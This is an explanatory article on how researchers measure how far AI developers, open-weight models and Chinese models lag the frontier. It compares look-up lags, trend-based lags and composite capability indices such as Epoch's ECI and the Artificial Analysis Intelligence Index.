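# How the lead of the top AI developer over its followers is measured

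## What it means for one developer to be ahead

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. They release new ones every few weeks or months, and researchers, governments and investors try to work out from these releases which company leads and by how much. They usually express the lead in months. Researchers estimate it in several ways and often get different results.

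Estimates of how far one model trails the best can differ by more than a factor of three. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that an American model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had reached the same score 2.2 months earlier. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model 3 to 6 months behind the best. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US standards institute NIST, ran its own tests and estimated a lag of about 8 months.

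### Score gap and lag

The frontier is the best score that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. Plotted over time, it never falls, and it rises in steps because models come out on particular days. The leader is the developer, or group of developers, whose model is on the frontier, and a follower is one whose best model is below it. A place on the frontier is relative to other models, so a leading model can still fall short of an absolute standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that topped Epoch's own index.

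On a graph of scores over time, the distance between leader and follower can be measured vertically or horizontally. The vertical distance is the score gap, the difference in points between their scores on a single date. The horizontal distance is the lag, the number of days or months between the leader reaching a score and the follower reaching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares two models' scores as of 3 December 2026, on a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a gap of 31 points. The lead can also be measured in time. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so the lag was 93 days.

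The size of the gap in points depends on both the lag in time and the speed of the frontier. The frontier gained about 31 points in those 93 days, or 10 points a month. At half that speed, the same lag would have meant a gap of about 15 points. A follower that stays exactly three months behind therefore falls further behind in points whenever progress speeds up.

A score gap also means little without its scale. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro had 52 points on 30 April 2026, 8 fewer than the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points in early 2026 between the best downloadable models and the best models that can't be downloaded, but its index uses different units, so the two gaps can't be compared directly. Even one firm's index can change its units. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version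 of its index with partly different tests in October, the corresponding gap went from 3 points to 12.

A good reason to state a lead as a lag is that months are the same unit everywhere. But a lag depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, one day for each day that passed, although Kimi had not changed. These are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to get where the leader is now, which has to be forecast.

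### Firms, weights and countries

The question of who is ahead covers three different comparisons. The first is between individual firms, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The second is between open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The third is between Chinese and American models.

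Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, or one country with another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* presents the first comparison as a way to track how quickly frontier abilities become widely accessible. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer decide who runs it, so the lag is roughly how long only a few companies have a new ability. The interest in countries is strategic. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) says the gap matters because it bears on "who controls the future", and that the United States and China are the pair to watch because they have the best models, most of the research and most of the computing power.

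The leading firm is usually only a short time ahead of the second, and firms trade places. Epoch AI calculated that seventeen models in turn held the top of its index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Before them, OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days. Some of the changes took place within one company (OpenAI's o1 displaced OpenAI's o1-mini), and Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, however small, so the typical firm's lead must have lasted somewhat longer than seven weeks. It is still short enough for the choice of test to decide which firm is first. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put OpenAI's new model 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra was ahead, at 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on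 software engineering*. An error of a few weeks matters little in an estimate of seven months, but it can be as large as one American firm's lead over another.

The well-studied lags are between groups of developers, so they cannot measure one firm's lead over another. Suppose OpenAI reaches some level in March, Anthropic in May, and an open-weight model in July. Open-weight models then lag closed ones by four months, counted from March. The lag would still be four months if Anthropic had reached that level a day after OpenAI, or never. A group reaches a level when its fastest member does, so a lag behind the group doesn't show the order or spacing of the firms within it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks firms, with OpenAI second to Anthropic in November 2026 and Google close behind, but a ranking on one date gives at most a gap in scores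 and doesn't show how many months separate the firms.

The gap between open and closed models is easy to confuse with the gap between Chinese and American ones, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. When *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the results hardly changed for the period since July 2024, when the American company Meta released Llama 3.1. For earlier dates, the Chinese models were notably further behind. Even today, not all top Chinese models are open, and not all open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max is closed, and in June 2026 it was slightly above every Chinese open-weight model in Epoch's table, though well within the margin of error. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 days for Kimi.

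According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch's average for open-weight models behind closed ones is four months, but it covers only the first months of 2026. The two averages don't contradict each other, because they compare different groups of models over different periods. Commentary still tends to mix the two comparisons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* uses a company's statement about one model as evidence of a national gap when it calls DeepSeek's remark that its model trails by 3 to 6 months broadly consistent with a seven-month American lead over China.

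The three estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro disagree for a reason other than this kind of mix-up. CAISI compares Chinese with American models, yaroslavvb compares open-weight with closed ones, and DeepSeek compares its own model with particular rivals. But in all three cases the follower is V4 Pro and the models ahead of it are closed and American.

### What a release date leaves out

Every method that turns a lead into time dates a model by its public release. People outside the company usually have no better date, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a rare case in which the dates of both internal access and public release are known. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's own documentation, cited by scaling01, employees had had access since 24 February, 42 days earlier,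 though possibly to a somewhat different version.

Such delays distort a lag only if they are unequal:

measured lag = lag between the finished models + follower's delay − leader's delay

If both companies wait six weeks before a release, the delays cancel out. If only the leader waits, the measured lag is six weeks too short. scaling01 says American labs test more thoroughly for safety, and suspects that the measured American lead over China is therefore too short, possibly by about a month.

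### Benchmarks, odds and the logistic curve

Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model solves. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. PortBench, which CAISI built and does not publish, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, careful testers repeat the test. Epoch, for instance, runs GPQA Diamond 16 times for each model. Scores also depend on the test conditions. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, tend to be lower than other testers' scores for the same models, probably because CAISI uses different instructions, different limits on the length of a model's work and different surrounding software.

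Percentage points are an awkward measure of a lead because a high score leaves little room for a higher one. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 96% of GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 90%, a difference of 6 points. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, they solved 79% and 46%, a difference of 33 points. The difference on the puzzles is more than five times as large, but DeepSeek's score on the science questions left only 10 points for GPT-5.5 to gain, of which it gained 6.

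Comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or p/(1 − p), deals with this. On the science questions, GPT-5.5's 96% chance is odds of 24 to 1 and DeepSeek's 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds were 2.7 times DeepSeek's. On the puzzles, they were 4.4 times DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5's advantage is still larger on the puzzles, but by much less than the percentages suggest.

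Several methods then need a rule that turns ability into a chance of success. The standard choice is the logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and x is the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, x = 0 and the model has a 50% chance of success. The chance approaches 100% as x rises and 0% as x falls, so the curve looks like a flattened S. The odds of success equal e^x, so adding a fixed amount to x multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x.

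A model with a 50% chance of solving a task has odds of 1. Adding 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to x multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the chance to 10/11, or 91%. Adding another 2.3 raises it to 100/101, or 99%. Both steps are the same gain in ability, but the first adds 41 percentage points and the second only 8. On CAISI's scale, which works the same way, every 200 points triple the odds, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points higher solves it three times in four.

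### Six ways to measure a lead

The simplest method measures a lead in time, as the number of days since the leader first reached the follower's current score. Composite capability scales, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and CAISI's scale, measure it as a difference in general ability, estimated with a statistical model from results on many benchmarks. Arena ratings are based on preference, so a developer leads if users who see two anonymous answers pick its model's answer more often.

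Time horizons compare developers by the length of the tasks their AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need for them. Training compute measures resources rather than results, by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch's rather speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is nearly seven times its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Market measures treat the company whose models customers use and pay for as the leader. By that standard, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, dismiss DeepSeek's celebrated R1 of January 2025 because they think nobody used it for economically valuable work.

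## Counting the months until a follower matches the leader's score

The simplest way to measure a lead uses only the models' scores and release dates, and gives the result in days or months. Leads measured this way can be compared across tests even when points on one test cannot be converted into points on another. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the top open-weight model in its cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Three weeks before, Epoch had published results from a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, in which open-weight models trailed closed ones by a similar margin, about seven months.

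People who use these figures also tend to ask about time. Someone who defends computer networks wants to know how long it will take, after a closed model learns to break into systems, before anyone can download a model that can do the same. In the debate about slowing down AI development, people compare the length of the lead with the length of a slowdown, so they would need a lead of 31 points converted into months. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, reasons that Chinese models are far enough behind for American companies to slow down for a month without losing the lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risks of AI very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement.

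### Looking up the date

Call the follower's score S. Among the leader's models, find the first that scored S or more, and note its release date, T. Then subtract T from the date of interest, D:

lag = D − T

In Raschka's comparison, S is Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 and T is 1 September 2026, the day Claude Fable 5.1 came out. The lag is 64 days if D is the day Kimi's weights were released, and 93 days if D is 3 December.

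The frontier had reached 368 by then, but the calculation does not use that number. yaroslavvb warns about this when giving the figure for GLM-5.2, another Z.ai model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score, 51, in March. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60, but the lag would have been 3.4 months even if it had scored 52 or 90.

Counting months uses only the order of the scores, so it gives the same lag on any scale that keeps that order. Suppose a leader's models solve 70% of a benchmark in January, 80% in April and 90% in July, and a follower's model solves 80% in October. The lag is six months, from April to October. Expressed as odds, the leader's scores are 2.3, 4 and 9 and the follower's is 4, and the lag is still six months. The lag therefore doesn't depend on whether a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale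 than in the middle, which matters a great deal when the lead is measured as a gap in scores.

The scale has to stay the same from one date to the next, so Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index instead of its Intelligence Index, which changes over time. Artificial Analysis calculates the Progress Index with an item response model, which estimates models' ability and tests' difficulty together so that models released years apart are comparable. yaroslavvb instead applied a single version of the Intelligence Index to every model back to 2023. But today's hard tests don't distinguish well between weak older models. A model called Solar Mini scored above the stronger open-weight models of early 2024, and yaroslavvb had to remove it by hand.

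The choice of scale can matter more than anything else in the calculation. In a reply to Abu Baker, another forum user looked up Kimi K3.1 Pro on Epoch's index, the ECI. Kimi scored 162 points, and GPT-5.5 Pro had been the first to exceed that score, on 23 April 2026. Moonshot released Kimi on 23 October, twelve days before it released the weights, so Kimi was six months behind at release. Counted to the same day with the same procedure, Kimi's lag on Raschka's index is 52 days, so the lag on the ECI is three and a half times as long.

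People also disagree about which of the leader's models should count. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* compares Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February and scored one point lower on Artificial Analysis' index. The post concludes that China is less than two months behind, although the two releases were 74 days apart. One commenter replied that the true gap is about six months, because Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model internally in February.

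### Why a lag grows daily and falls in steps

Kimi's lag grew daily because S and T stay fixed between a follower's releases while D advances. New models from the leader widen the gap in points but don't change T. The lag shrinks only when the follower releases a stronger model, and then it drops all at once. A graph of the lag over time therefore has a sawtooth shape.

It follows that a model's lag on its release day is the shortest it will ever have. Raschka's release-day lags for open-weight models behind closed ones run from about two months to six:

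| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

A follower's average lag is longer than its lag on the day it releases a model. If a company releases a new model every four months, and each is three months behind the leader on release day, the company's lag grows from three months to seven before the next release, drops back to three, and averages five. Both three and five months are correct measures of how far behind it is, and it isn't always clear which one has been published.

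The frontier also rises in steps, which can keep a follower's lag from falling even when the follower improves. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 has 148.2 points and GLM-5.1, which came out ten weeks later, has 149.9. The first closed model to reach either score was GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out on 7 August 2025, so both lags are counted from that date. Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind when it came out, and GLM-5.1 was 243 days behind despite its higher score. If GLM-5.1 had scored slightly above GPT-5, its lag would have been counted from the release of a later closed model.

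### Dividing the gap by the speed of progress

The second procedure smooths out these steps. It fits a straight line to the frontier's scores over time, and divides the follower's distance below the line by the line's slope:

lag = score gap ÷ points gained per month

A forum calculation that runs to February 2026 used ECI scores to estimate how many months each of eight laboratories was behind the frontier. From April 2024 on, the frontier gained about 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 a month, and a straight line fit this rise well (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). So a laboratory whose best model is 5 points below the line is four months behind.

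The division, unlike the look-up, makes sense only if a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in this sense, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

| Laboratory | Shortest lag in months | Longest lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
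| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

A negative lag means that a laboratory's model scored above the trend line for its date. OpenAI's lag of −1.6 months in December 2024 means that its model scored 2 points above the trend line, which reached that level about seven weeks later. Because this lead is measured against the trend and not against a rival, it would have been the same if a competitor had released an equally good model the next day. A look-up cannot give a follower a negative lag, because if the follower's model beats all the leader's scores, there is no date on which the leader matched it.

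Two of the laboratories have their longest and shortest lags in the same month, just before and just after a release. Anthropic went from 7.1 months behind to 1.2 in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek went from 11.9 months behind to 1.8 within weeks, as it released V3 and then R1.

Meta is the most extreme case. In February 2026 it was 19.5 months behind and had long been without a competitive model. On 8 April it released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1 in Epoch's table, a level Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 62 days earlier. A laboratory's lag depends on when it last released a model as well as on what it can build, so a very long lag may mostly reflect the release schedule.

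### When the two procedures disagree

The same score gap gives a shorter lag when progress is faster. Eight ECI points are 6.4 months at 1.25 points a month, but only 3.2 months at 2.5. The procedures give different lags when the speed has changed. Suppose the frontier rose by 1.25 points a month for years and then by 2.5 for the last three months. It gained 7.5 points in those three months, and the half point before that took 0.4 months, so it was 8 points lower 3.4 months ago. A look-up in the actual history gives roughly that lag, while dividing the gap by the long-run speed gives 6.4 months.

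Steps in the frontier have a similar effect. Say a leader scores 100 in January and 112 in July, a gain of 2 points a month, and a follower scores 102 in October. The leader first matched or exceeded 102 with its July model, so the look-up gives a lag of three months. A straight line through the leader's scores passes 102 in February, which gives a lag of eight months. Dividing the 10 points between the follower and the leader's latest model by 2 points a month gives five months. The example exaggerates the problem because this leader takes six months between models. On Epoch's index, the top model has usually changed after about seven weeks, so the steps should normally shift a lag by weeks.

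The look-up can also give the longer lag. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days (4.3 months) behind in Raschka's look-up but only 1.8 months behind the ECI trend. The two figures come from different indexes, which may explain much of the difference. But a look-up also gives a longer lag when the leader's model scores above the trend line, because it dates that score from the model's release, and the trend line reaches the same score later.

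In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months and 7 points. It compared the 7-point gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart, so the gap was consistent with the lag.

For early 2026, Epoch AI reported a gap of four months and 8 points, and compared the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At the forum calculation's rate of 1.25 points a month, 8 points would take 6.4 months. Gaining 8 points in four months would require 2 points a month, but the frontier gained only about one a month in Epoch's table. The strict look-ups for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 also gave lags well over four months, at 173 and 243 days. Epoch's own rule for when a follower has matched a level therefore probably shortens its average considerably.

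### Looking backward and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and it set new highs on several benchmarks. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 matched several of those scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. This lag can be dated to January, when open-weight models reached the level closed models had reached 4.3 months earlier, or to September, when open-weight models still needed 4.3 months to reach the level of closed models at that time.

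The number is the same, but nobody could measure the forward-looking lag when o1-preview came out, and it became known only in January. Today's forward-looking lag can't be measured until a follower reaches today's frontier.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tracks open-weight and closed models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. For each accuracy level, it in effect measures the time from when a closed model first passes that level to when an open-weight model does. At any moment, there are some levels that only closed models have passed, and an average across levels that leaves these out will understate the lag.

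Suppose a leader passes four score levels on the same day, and followers will match them after 2, 4, 8 and 12 months. The true average lag is 6.5 months. After five months, followers have matched only the first two levels, with an average lag of 3 months. Counting the two unmatched levels as five months each raises the average only to 4. Medical statisticians face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They don't know how long those patients will live, but leaving them out would make the illness look deadlier than it is.

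Dating each delay by the follower's release partly solves the problem. Every delay that ended in a given month is known by the end of that month, so unfinished delays don't make recent lags look shorter than old ones. But the average then covers only levels that followers have matched, including some that the leader passed long before. In January 2026, for example, Kimi K2.5 passed a level on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that closed models had passed about ten months earlier. Kimi was less than ten months behind, because its top score matched a more recent closed model.

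Dividing the score gap by the follower's future speed, instead of the leader's past speed, gives a forecast of today's forward-looking lag. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points short of the frontier score of 368. If open-weight models gain 10 points a month, about as fast as the frontier had been gaining, one of them will reach 368 in early March 2027. At 5 points a month, it will take until June. The network defender is asking about this future date, which the backward-looking lag of 93 days predicts only if followers cover the last 31 points as fast as the leader did.

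### What the lag would be if the leaders slowed down

All these figures come from a period when the leading companies were mostly developing as fast as they could. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object that the figures are therefore a poor guide to a deliberate slowdown. They want American companies to slow down to allow more time for safety work, and they argue that for that purpose we need to know what the gap between the United States and China would be if the companies did.

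The number of months depends on where China's AI capability comes from. Some comes from China's own computing power, talent and data. The rest comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, returning employees, training environments bought from American suppliers, the use of American models in research, and distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Distillation gets particular attention because it plausibly matters a great deal and is relatively easy to do something about.

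The measured lag can't show whether a follower is copying the leader or advancing by its own efforts. For example, a leader gains 10 points a month, and two followers are each three months and 30 points behind. One follower only copies, so its score is always the leader's score from three months earlier. The other gains 10 points a month by its own efforts. The two followers have identical scores and lags until the leader halves its speed. The copier slows down three months later, and its lag stays at three months. The independent follower closes the gap by 5 points a month, catches up after six months and then moves ahead.

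There is little evidence on which kind of follower China is. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This shows that Chinese developers use the technique, but not how many months it saves them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that output from the best models is a very useful start for training a model to reason, but not the main driver of Chinese progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Followers with so much less computing power must be making up for it somehow, but they could be using better methods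 of their own or borrowed ones.

 

A supporter of the measure can answer that the objection applies only to plans that would change how fast the leaders advance. Someone protecting a hospital's network has no such plan, so it makes no difference to them whether a downloadable model's ability came from its developer's own work or from the leaders'.

Calculations about a slowdown also start from the lag. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, rather than a lead of a few months. He roughly estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and could do research 1.9 times as fast from the same level. It could therefore give up some of its lead for safety and regain it later. At that speed, an American laboratory that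 had lost its whole lead would need a little over three months to get ahead by three months of the Chinese laboratory's progress. But Parrack also calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can distill American models or steal their weights, and tilmanr and Schaeffer make a similar point.

If the follower does not speed up, the leader can stop completely for less than the forward-looking lag without losing the lead, whether or not the follower copies. Abu Baker's one-month slowdown is short enough on every estimate for 2026 given so far, from about two months to eight, if the forward-looking lag is at least as long as the backward-looking one. Lifland's many years are too long on all of these estimates, and whether a six-month pause is short enough depends on which estimate one believes.

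## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

The Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis indices, which gave such different lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro, each combine many benchmarks into one number, but they use different tests and combine them differently.

No single benchmark covers more than a few years of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. GPT-2 was much more capable than OpenAI's first GPT model, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. A comparison over several years therefore needs several benchmarks, but models from different years have usually been tested on different ones. The paper's data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contain only 1,324 scores, about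 a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table.

A plain average doesn't work on a table with so many gaps, because a model tested mostly on hard benchmarks will look worse than a weaker one tested on easy benchmarks.

### Linking tests through the models that took both

Exam boards have long had to compare scores from different tests. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, has new questions every year, but a score from 2015 is comparable to one from 2025. As the blogger datamager explains, exams are linked by repeating some questions of known difficulty. Item response models use these overlaps to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together. The same method can be applied to AI by treating whole benchmarks as questions, with AI models that were tested on more than one benchmark providing the links.

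Suppose three models have taken two benchmarks between them, and only model B has taken both:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 50% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| C | not tested | 50% | 50% |

A, B and C all average 50%, but a logistic curve separates their abilities. On this curve, where x is ability minus difficulty, scores of 10%, 50% and 90% correspond to x = −2.2, 0 and 2.2. If the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0, A's score of 50% there gives it an ability of 0, and B's 90% gives it an ability of 2.2. B scored 10% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4.4. C scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is also 4.4. C is therefore as far above B as B is above A, although A and C have no test in common. Based on these values, C should score 99% on the easy benchmark and A should score 1%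 on the hard one.

C's position depends on B's score as well as its own. If B had scored 5% on the hard benchmark instead of 10%, the benchmark would look harder and C's ability would be 5.1. When only one model links two groups of benchmarks, one unlucky result for that model would move every model whose position depends on that link. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

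### Epoch's equation

Ho and colleagues give each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise around the point where capability equals difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the current version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. The ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. So ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capabilities.

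To fit the equation, Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard program then adjusted all these numbers together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The fit used no release dates or training compute, so the method did not assume the steady rise in capabilities over time that appears in the results.

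Some scores count for more than others, though nobody sets the benchmarks' weights by hand. When a model scores about 50% on ARC-AGI, one more ECI point should add about 5 percentage points. At 98%, the same gain should add less than half a percentage point, so a score that high shows little about how capable the model is. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

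The current ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. They include some that top models mastered long ago, such as WinoGrande and the general-knowledge test MMLU. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that these older benchmarks extend the series back to earlier models. Epoch has replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. CAISI uses its own variant of the item response model.

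### Why the scale needs two anchors

In the three-model example, setting the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0 was arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the differences between them unchanged, and therefore the predicted scores too. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave the predicted scores unchanged. Since all these versions fit the data equally well, someone has to choose a zero point and a unit, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water to define his scale.

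Ho and colleagues did this by giving the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch instead uses two well-known models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and B in the example were these two models, 2.2 units would equal 20 points and C would be at 170.

The paper's results can be converted to ECI points in the same way. On the paper's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's 1.60 becomes 125, close to the 126 in the table Epoch AI published in May 2026. The frontier advances 0.55 units a year, which becomes 13 points a year, fairly near the 15 in the forum calculation.

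On the paper's scale, the ten best models of late 2025 lay within about 0.2 units of each other, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all had models among them. At a speed of 0.55 units a year, that gap is a little over four months of progress.

The distances depend on the slopes, however, and the three-model example assumed that both slopes were 1. If the hard benchmark's slope were half the easy one's, C would be at 190 instead of 170, and its lead over B would be 40 points instead of 20, though the order of the three models would be the same. Four scores are too few to determine which slope is right, and estimating it would require more models that took both tests.

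A scale can rank models reliably even if it measures the distances between them poorly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality. When Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for possible contamination, the ranking of the models hardly changed (0.998, where 1 is an identical order). But the distances between models changed enough to move the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, against a main estimate of 0.73. Errors in distance affect a lag calculated by dividing the gap by the speed of progress much more than they affect a look-up, which needs only the order of the models.

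### How well the fit describes real scores

Ho and colleagues compared the scores their equation predicts with the actual ones. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The ranking of models, such as GPT-5 above o3, also looked right to people who had used them.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the composite capability score predicts a model's time horizon, which was not used in the fit. Time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest, which gave an R² of 0.85. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison had a median R² of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. The composite seems to measure something that most individual benchmarks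 measure less well.

The paper also looked for changes in the speed of progress, which affect any lag calculated by dividing a capability gap by that speed. In the best fit, progress at the frontier sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The distance of 0.2 units between the ten best models would be nearly seven months at the earlier speed and three and a half at the later one. The evidence for this acceleration is modest, because the detection method also found one 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

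None of these tests shows that the scale can separate two firms at the frontier. The data cover models from weak early ones to GPT-5, and over that range almost any sensible measure will predict a large part of the differences between them. Two leading models may be only a few points apart, so an error in the fit that hardly affects R² can change which one ranks first.

ECI scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in, and its *Epoch Capabilities Index* says that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points in the May 2026 table, but after Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in October, GPT-5.5 Pro was above Kimi's 162. A lag calculated from one edition of the index should therefore not be compared with scores from another.

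### A weighted average

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is much simpler. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge), and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Test | What models have to do | Weight | Private questions or answers |
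|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with thousands of source files | 15% | yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% | yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | no |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% | yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% | no |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks in a terminal | 15% | no |
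| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making up answers | 15% | yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | 10% | no |

Most scores are percentages, but AA-Briefcase rates models by comparing them in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts these ratings to percentages by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so the best rating in October (1,812) counts as 66%. Like the weights, this conversion is a matter of judgement.

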